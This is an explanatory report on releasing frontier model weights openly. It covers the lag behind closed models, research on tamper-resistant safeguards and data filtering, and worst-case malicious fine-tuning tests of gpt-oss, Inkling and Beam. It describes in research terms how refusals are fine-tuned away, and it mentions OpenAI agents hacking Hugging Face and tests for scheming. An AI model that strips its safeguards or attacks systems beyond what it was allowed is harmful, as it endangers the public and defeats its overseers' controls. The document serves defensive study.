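# Releasing frontier AI models openly: when to withhold the weights, what misuse to expect and how to earn revenue

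## What it means to publish a model's weights

A large language model produces text, and increasingly carries out whole tasks on a computer, by running its input through a long series of calculations. The model's weights are the numbers that determine the results of those calculations. Most of the companies with the strongest models keep the weights secret and sell access to the models. Others publish the weights online, where anyone can download the model, run it and modify it.

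On October 23, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on one widely used index, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Twelve days after the launch, Moonshot put the weights online. A developer in that position has to decide how much potential for misuse is too much, and how to earn money from a model that competitors may run for free. Governments have to decide whether to step in before the weights are released, and work out what they can still do afterwards.

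### Training, fine-tuning and hosting

A new model starts with random weights. In training, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text, has it predict what comes next, and after each batch adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips and months of work. The result is a file of trained weights. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, yet even the largest version of its file fits on an external hard disk. TrustList's *Ergo launch* gives the download size as 626 gigabytes to 2.22 terabytes, depending on how precisely the file records each weight.

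Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It costs a small fraction of the original run, and developers do it often. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 from July, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it for any purpose.

Storing a model's weights is easy, but running the model is harder because the weights have to be loaded into the memory of expensive chips. Most users therefore go through a host, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access. The host may be the model's developer, as when Amazon serves Ergo on its cloud, or a company that had no part in making the model.

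### From closed service to open source

With a closed model such as Claude or GPT, the user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on the developer's or a partner's machines. With an open-weight model, the user can download the weights. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with the code and enough information about the training data for an outsider to study and rebuild it. Real releases fall in between. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, gives Nvidia's Nemotron as the main example in *Open Language Models* (2026). Nvidia publishes much of the training data, but not all of it. Licences add further conditions.

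Open-source AI in the strict sense has had an official definition since late October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative (OSI) released version 1.0, as Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) reported. The OSI has also maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998. That older definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, but it was unclear what that form was for a neural network. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists four parts: the software that turned raw data into a training set, the software that ran the training, the weights, and all the training data that the developer may legally share.

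The developer must share any data that others may copy and pass on. If data is public or for sale but can't be passed on, the developer must state exactly where to get it. If data can't be shared at all, as with medical records, the developer must describe it in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Some critics wanted developers to share all the data. The OSI replied that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. The point is still disputed.

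When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, all models of interest mainly to researchers. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The OSI treats these results as a learning exercise and does not certify models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. (Mozilla prints the OSI's older ten-point checklist for software beside this finding, but the data requirement comes from the 2024 definition.) Fully open models do exist, including a Swiss public consortium's, but what the press calls "open-source AI" is nearly always open-weight. Someone with only the weights can run, probe and fine-tune a model, but cannot trace a strange behaviour back to the data that caused it.

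### What the developer gives up

A developer sees every request made to its own service. Anthropic, for instance, automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. A developer can do neither when the model runs on somebody else's computer, because the requests never pass through the developer and there is no account to close.

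A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to update every copy. If someone discovers a trick that gets past a closed model's refusals, the developer can fix the service for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. It also cannot recall the model, because taking down the download page doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

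According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses some options for controlling its use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people can download the files, pass them on and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. A copy works as well as the original, costs almost nothing to make and needs no internet connection. There is no register of who has one. The developer can still monitor use and ban users on its own service, but a banned user can go to another host or run the model at home. The published model keeps its trained refusals, but people who have the weights can train them away.

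Developers have little control over a model's weights after sharing them, as Meta learned early. In February 2023, it gave the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied, but the weights soon leaked. The leak still appears in the reading list for Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but publishing them can't be undone. Moonshot sells access to a model before releasing its weights, which leaves a short gap in which it could still change its mind. Kimi K3 went on sale on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27, and eleven days is not long to test a model and act on the result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) treats the weights as still to come. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body.)

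### The main releases, and who leads

The table draws on the timeline in Lambert's lecture, and its last three rows draw on Lambert's *Podcast #21* (2026) and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The last column, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), shows how many days earlier a closed model had reached the same score.

| Release | Model | Developer | Days behind at release |
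|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | LLaMA | Meta (US) | – |
| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta (US) | – |
| Dec 2023 | Mixtral | Mistral AI (France) | – |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Apr 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) | – |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | – |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 |
| Aug 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | – |
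| Nov 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 |
| Nov 2026 | Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | – |
| Dec 2026 | Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

Meta led in open-weight models at first, and Chinese companies lead now. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models of different years on one scale, Raschka found the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 on December 3, 2026, the American model Ergo at 323, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 368. Ergo replaced Inkling 2 Small as the leading American open model, and Lambert puts Inkling 2 Small at about the level of GLM-5.3. Chinese open models also lead on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. By Mozilla's count, eight of its ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. The count leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI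 or Anthropic, so it is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

### How far behind are open models?

People usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long an open model takes to match a closed one. Raschka's method, the simplest, counts the days from when a public closed model first scored as high as the open model to when the open model's weights came out. For Kimi K3.1 Pro that was 64 days. The count keeps growing until a better open model arrives, so by December 3 it had reached 93.

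Epoch AI, a research group, averages over such ups and downs. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the latest date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recomputed the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the reruns. Open models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This test is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's best-estimate score has to be strictly higher.

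The evaluator METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. In this fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the closed leader can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as the open leader can. The task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued. However, Mozilla calls its computation a simplified reproduction, and Epoch's figures weakly suggest that the gap is widening, since its average lag for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

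The lag is often longer in particular fields. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months for cyber skills in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October, of 6 to 7 months for cyber skills, and about 7 months on a visual reasoning test. CAISI's overall measure put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier in April, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported.

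The smaller numbers deserve some distrust because developers can tune a model towards public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Amazon (2026) reported a similar pattern when it announced its open model, Ergo. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On coding tasks that Amazon drew from its own business and kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon chose those tasks, and its own model scored highest among the open ones. Difficulty may also explain part of the gap, since Kimi scored only 35.7 on a hard public science test, against 70.2 for Claude Fable 5.2. Even so, a buyer who read only the DeepSWE scores would think the gap had closed.

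These estimates all compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Leading labs hold back some of their best systems, and both Epoch and Raschka warn that this can hide part of the gap. Some people worry about the hidden part itself, and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no lab may use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for 90 days. None of these sources estimates the size of the hidden part. Together, the estimates suggest that open models trail the best public model by about four months on broad tests. They trail the best model in existence by at least that much, and probably more.

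### Why people want open weights

Users want open weights for mostly practical reasons. They pay only for computing, which is usually cheaper. A bank or hospital can run the model on its own machines, so no data goes back to the developer. The permanence that worries security officials also helps users, since no supplier can change the model or switch it off. Mozilla also points to uses that no large company was likely to serve, such as speech models for te reo Māori and a model that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone with no signal. Those examples involve small or specialised models, so they make a good case for openness in general but a weaker one for publishing a company's most capable model.

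Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work, including part of AISI's own. Outsiders can also use them to check a developer's claims, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* counts deeper inspection among the main benefits. Supporters compare open models with Linux, the open-source operating system, whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. The comparison is limited because nobody can find a fault in a trillion weights the way a programmer can point to a faulty line of code. The case of Hugging Face, the site where most developers post their weights, is more persuasive. After OpenAI agents hacked it in July 2026, its staff needed a capable model to analyse the attack and used an open one because questions about the incident set off the closed models' security filters, according to *Media Monitor*.

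Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told *MIT Technology Review* that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent the concentration of power on a massive scale. If a few companies hold the only strong models, they decide who may use them and for what. Publishing weights reduces that control, but much of it passes to whoever owns the data centres, because people with less hardware can only run weaker models. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on one graphics chip scores twenty-three below.

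In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues grant that openness has done far more good than harm for most software and most AI so far, but argue that for some very capable models the risks may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits.

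## Why safeguards come off an open model, and attempts to make them last

Refusals are easy to train out of a published model, because the knowledge needed to answer dangerous requests stays in the weights. Very capable open models would be less worrying if they kept refusing such requests no matter who ran them.

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during its original training, called pretraining, from text that includes some material on virology, toxic chemicals and computer security. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, including refusals, which mostly affects when it uses that knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier research that removing a capability from a pretrained model is extremely hard. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an older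 description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model, so a little more training can bring them back.

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability in steps, the number of times an attacker has to adjust the weights to undo it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary refusals break after a handful of steps. People can even weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are in circulation. A developer can also ship a separate filter that screens requests and answers, but anyone running the model can leave it off.

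Some researchers have tried to remove hazardous knowledge from the model after pretraining, which they call unlearning. One common method, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces near-random internal activity while other text produces the usual activity. Inventors of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of harmful training examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other teams test these defences, the best hold for several hundred training steps and most for only dozens.

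### Training a model so that harmful fine-tuning fails

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build the attack into the training. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that has already been through unlearning. In each round, the developer makes a temporary copy, attacks it with 64 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text and checks how much ability has come back. The developer then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less. If θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after an attack, training looks for the θ that minimises

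λ₁ × (average of L_resist(attack(θ)) over many attacks) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

L_resist is low when the attacked copy is very uncertain about the next word of a hazardous text. L_retain is low when the original still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity stays close to where it started. The developer uses the two λs to set how much each term counts. The choice of L_resist mattered a lot. An earlier version simply maximized the attacker's prediction errors, and the model learned to produce huge errors for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered.

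The team ran 750 rounds on Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. They tested it on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. On the biology questions, the undefended model scored 70.5%, where guessing would score 25%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before any attack and 35.2% on average after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. A model protected by RMU went from 31.2% back up to 64.9% under attack.

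This protection lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three versions the team built, for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

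### A defence can pass one set of tests and fail the next

Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original attacks on the published TAR model for biology, using the original code. They ran each attack five times and changed only the random seed, which affects, for example, the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the score back to about 45%. This time, the best run of every attack passed 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The original figures fell within the range of the new results, so Tamirisa and colleagues had not misreported them. But an attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best result, so the average result is a poor measure of safety.

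A second defence, RepNoise, had the same weakness. Its inventors reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues shuffled those examples, some runs produced a model about as harmful as one with no defence.

Even the format of a test could change the result. An early version of the TAR model scored at chance on biology questions in their standard format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning, so the model still had much of the knowledge. A corrected version no longer had this problem, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. TAR had also cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 74.4% to 4.8%, and on a programming test from 54.7% to 21.1%. Tamirisa and colleagues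 had measured general ability mainly with multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick the right letter even if it can no longer write a sensible paragraph.

Qi and colleagues also found that some attacks had failed because training became unstable in the first few steps and damaged the model. The knowledge was still in the model, and attacks that avoided the instability recovered it. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know even though it doesn't cover longer attacks.

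Researchers have only partly followed this advice. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a reproducibility crisis in evaluation, in which each team picks its own attacks and measure of success. It offers a shared set of nine attacks, tested on 21 open models and defended versions. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even a thorough fine-tuning test is incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can also interfere with its prompts or internal activity, using far fewer resources.

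### Leaving the dangerous material out

Because knowledge is so hard to remove from a trained model, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, a team from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, did this with a two-stage filter. They had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Any training document with at least two of these terms went on to a small classifier trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so the whole filter used less than 1% of the computing that training required. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training set.

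The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so the team also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The filtered models kept resisting through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one such defence, circuit breaking, but had no such effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, a far better trade-off than TAR's. However, the team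 trained its models only until the unfiltered version got half of the WMDP biology questions right, and they couldn't compete with other open models of their size.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number, because the attack took about 17 hours on two chips and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the main obstacle may be getting training data for the attack. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. They didn't test that idea, but they did test adding false facts about biological threats to the model's training data. This failed, and the extra documents often raised the model's scores, perhaps because they made it more familiar with biology in general.

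### What the newer experiments found

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the finding that filtering has a more than tenfold advantage, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists it among the most durable defences. Experiments published in 2026 mostly support that ranking but make the size of the advantage look much less certain.

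Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models are too weak to show any dangerous ability. They filtered out individual tokens as well as whole documents. One reason was that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. If a model can learn from such phrases, a filter that removes only whole documents must either leave them in or discard a lot of good text.

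The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering out medical text had a larger effect on larger models. At the largest size, the model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Outside medicine, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one, apart from a slight loss in biology. Token filtering also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on toxic text had suggested that a model needs to see bad material to reject it.

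*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found the same trend with size in protein models of up to three billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but did not affect their performance on other proteins. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

A large gap in knowledge isn't necessarily hard to fill, though. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, the one with token filtering needed 13 times as much text as an RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered one. The one with document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*, needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training.

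In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used the discarded documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text it then took for each model to match an unfiltered one. The RMU models had also been trained on filtered data.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and suppression |
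|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression during pretraining made the largest model about 20 times harder to retrain than document filtering alone, with almost no effect on how well it predicted general text. However, it made the model worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. Fine-tuning still undid every method. It took about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to undo document filtering, and about 20 times as many to undo suppression. The amount of text needed to undo document filtering also doesn't increase with model size.

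The figure of 100,000 tokens is hard to reconcile with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Part of the difference probably comes from how each study judged that a model had recovered. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did, and the attacker had trained it on the same kind of article. A model can make some of that progress by learning vocabulary and style, but *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions, which a model can't answer through style. The models, subjects and filters also differed, so there is no single answer yet to how long filtering lasts. I am more confident in the ranking of the methods than in any of the multiples.

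All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. Amazon's Ergo has about 160 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Several large developers say that they filter dangerous material out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or whether this worked. The little evidence from large companies is discouraging. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Inkling's developer, Thinking Machines, calls the removal of dangerous knowledge "an active research question rather than an established solution".

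### Knowledge, skills and documents supplied later

Filtering works best when an ability depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, as much of the specialised biology in *Deep Ignorance* does. A model that wasn't trained on the relevant papers can't easily infer their contents from the rest of the internet.

Filtering training data may do less to prevent toxic language, because a model can be rude without any special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, which had been trained on data with toxic and other harmful text filtered out, and found that they weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering can block knowledge but not general tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report in their survey that filtering worked for broad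 areas of science or engineering but failed for some niche scientific topics.

Filtering is even harder for coding. To find a security flaw, a programmer needs to understand how software works and notice where it goes wrong, and people learn both from ordinary code. A filter could remove hacking manuals from the training data, but the general skill would remain, and a filter strict enough to remove that skill would ruin the model for programmers. Defenders also need the same abilities as attackers, an overlap that Casper and colleagues list among the open questions for filtering. A developer can therefore infer little about preventing cyberattacks from a filter's success in biology.

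Filtering has another gap even in biology, because a model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. With the summary, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, stopped them from using the summaries. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

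How much this matters depends on what the user could do alone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper for the model can also read it. But an agent with a search tool can look for papers itself, and the user may not understand a paper they can read. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model with no background in a subject may also search badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. The developer of a closed model could use this gap in its knowledge by keeping sensitive documents in a separate library and opening it only to trusted users, but nobody can enforce such a rule on a downloaded copy.

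### What remains unsolved

Several of the 16 open problems that Casper and colleagues describe concern the basic science of filtering training data. Nobody can yet predict which training texts will produce which abilities, or whether a dangerous ability might emerge from documents that each look harmless. Larger models learn more from fewer examples, so they may need stricter filters. A filter also has to work in many languages and on images as well as text. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter failed, and may then have to start again.

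Defences added after training would be far more convenient, since a developer could apply them to a finished model. Casper and colleagues suggest running them for longer, or training against other attacks as well as fine-tuning. They also acknowledge that such methods may have a fundamental limit and never work on some kinds of knowledge.

Progress is hard to judge while developers publish so little. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. Thinking Machines has since described such a study of Inkling.

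It is also unclear whether any of these defences would hinder attackers much in practice. Casper and colleagues note that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attacks are also coming to require less skill. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once an attacker has an AI assistant to do the engineering, a safeguard does little more than make the attack more expensive. If so, it may be most valuable to measure how hard it is to collect the data for an attack and how good that data has to be, which O'Brien and colleagues left for later.

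## Testing the worst case before release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can train their own versions of it. Some of those versions will refuse nothing, and someone may also train one to be better at a dangerous task. The developer still needs to test the version it releases, because most people will use it unchanged, but those tests show little about what a determined attacker could do with the model.

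In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss, the open model that OpenAI published in August 2025, with a version they had trained to stop refusing and to be better at biology. One test requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The published model scored zero because it refused the questions, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts. The zero would be a reasonable guide to what an ordinary user could get from a closed model, but the higher score matters more for an open model because anyone with enough money and skill can do similar training.

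The team, all at OpenAI, calls its method malicious fine-tuning. In this worst-case test, the developer trains a model to be as dangerous as possible in one domain and then measures what it can do. The team notes that developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the published version refused unsafe requests.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

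OpenAI's safety policy tracks three areas of severe risk: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The team tested gpt-oss on biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement, because the model was far from the level that would worry the company and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

The imagined attacker was a skilled team with millions of dollars to spend on computing. It could collect its own training data but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its best training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. The researchers first made a version that refused almost nothing, and found they could do this without harming its general abilities.

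For biology, they then trained the model further on specialist questions and on using a web browser, since OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing raises biology scores. They put extra effort into training it to spot mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest behind human experts.

They compared the altered gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse requests. The table shows how the altered gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four biology tests.

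| Test | What the model has to do | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
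| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose errors in protocols that aren't online | Worse | Clearly better |

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level, and the altered gpt-oss stayed below o3 overall, so the team inferred that even a well-funded attacker would probably not get gpt-oss to High. This argument depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. OpenAI was also already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold was no longer far away.

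The team gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser but compared it with other open models that had no such training, so the results probably overstate how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. When the team tested the published version of gpt-oss without browsing, some other open model already scored about as well on most tests.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests with the team. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. So the finding that the altered model stayed below o3 comes from OpenAI's own tests, not SecureBio's.

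Cybersecurity training made much less difference. The team had the model practise on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. On harder, professional-level challenges kept out of training, the altered model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error and the model stayed below o3. The team also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together. Without hints, every model, including o3, failed every time.

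The researchers gave several explanations. The published gpt-oss never refused these challenges, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing gave the model useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on promising ideas too early. None of the other techniques the team tried added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts would help, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while privately searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

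These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. They also warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might one day reach the High capability level.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

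In July 2026, Thinking Machines published Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that accepts text, images and audio. The company's own staff tested the model's knowledge of weapons and hacking, its ability to apply that knowledge, and its responses to harmful requests in 17 languages.

Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treats vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

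Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fine-tuning study to find out how dangerous Inkling could become. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions versions with their refusals suppressed, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company asked whether Inkling was more capable than existing open models, and whether its image and audio input or its ease of customisation would make a harmful ability easier to use. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

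This assessment covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's, but outsiders can check much less of it because the company gives no scores for the altered versions. The safety scores in the model card are for the published version, which got 78.0% on a set of adversarial requests, for example. Willison said the card is much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

Even the more detailed reports leave a lot out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several of them with a list of 23 reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests. Only eight of the criteria were fully met by at least one report, and a typical report met far fewer for any single test.

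### Releases without a worst-case test

Before Inkling, gpt-oss was the only leading open model known to have had a worst-case test. Major releases with no known worst-case test include Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open coding model with 32 billion weights. Meta tested the model without malicious fine-tuning because it assumes that a malicious user is not an expert in developing language models. It found the model no more dangerous than three other open models, and said it intends to explore fine-tuning in future tests. Meta also noticed that models sometimes gave a general outline of an attack instead of carrying it out, possibly because of their safety training. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect that training more than a lack of ability.

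Meta's assumption is weak because one expert can alter a model for everyone else. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, points out that a single person can strip a model's safeguards and pass the altered copy to many others. It also argues that only well-resourced groups can retrain and run the very largest open models. This limit offers some protection for a model with a trillion weights, but much less for one with 32 billion.

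Beam, an American open model with 501 billion weights, came out in November 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models on biology tests, but those tests include no version trained to be dangerous. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the other models refused 35.9% or less. But Beam also scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, and this was the highest score of the 13 models. Someone could train away Beam's refusals, and its knowledge would remain. Reflection AI rates the biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam adds nothing material to what comparable open models can already do. Testing a version trained to be dangerous would have been a better check of that claim.

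### Does AI help novices with biology?

OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps people, but its tests measure the model alone. The best way to measure help is to give the same task to people with and without AI.

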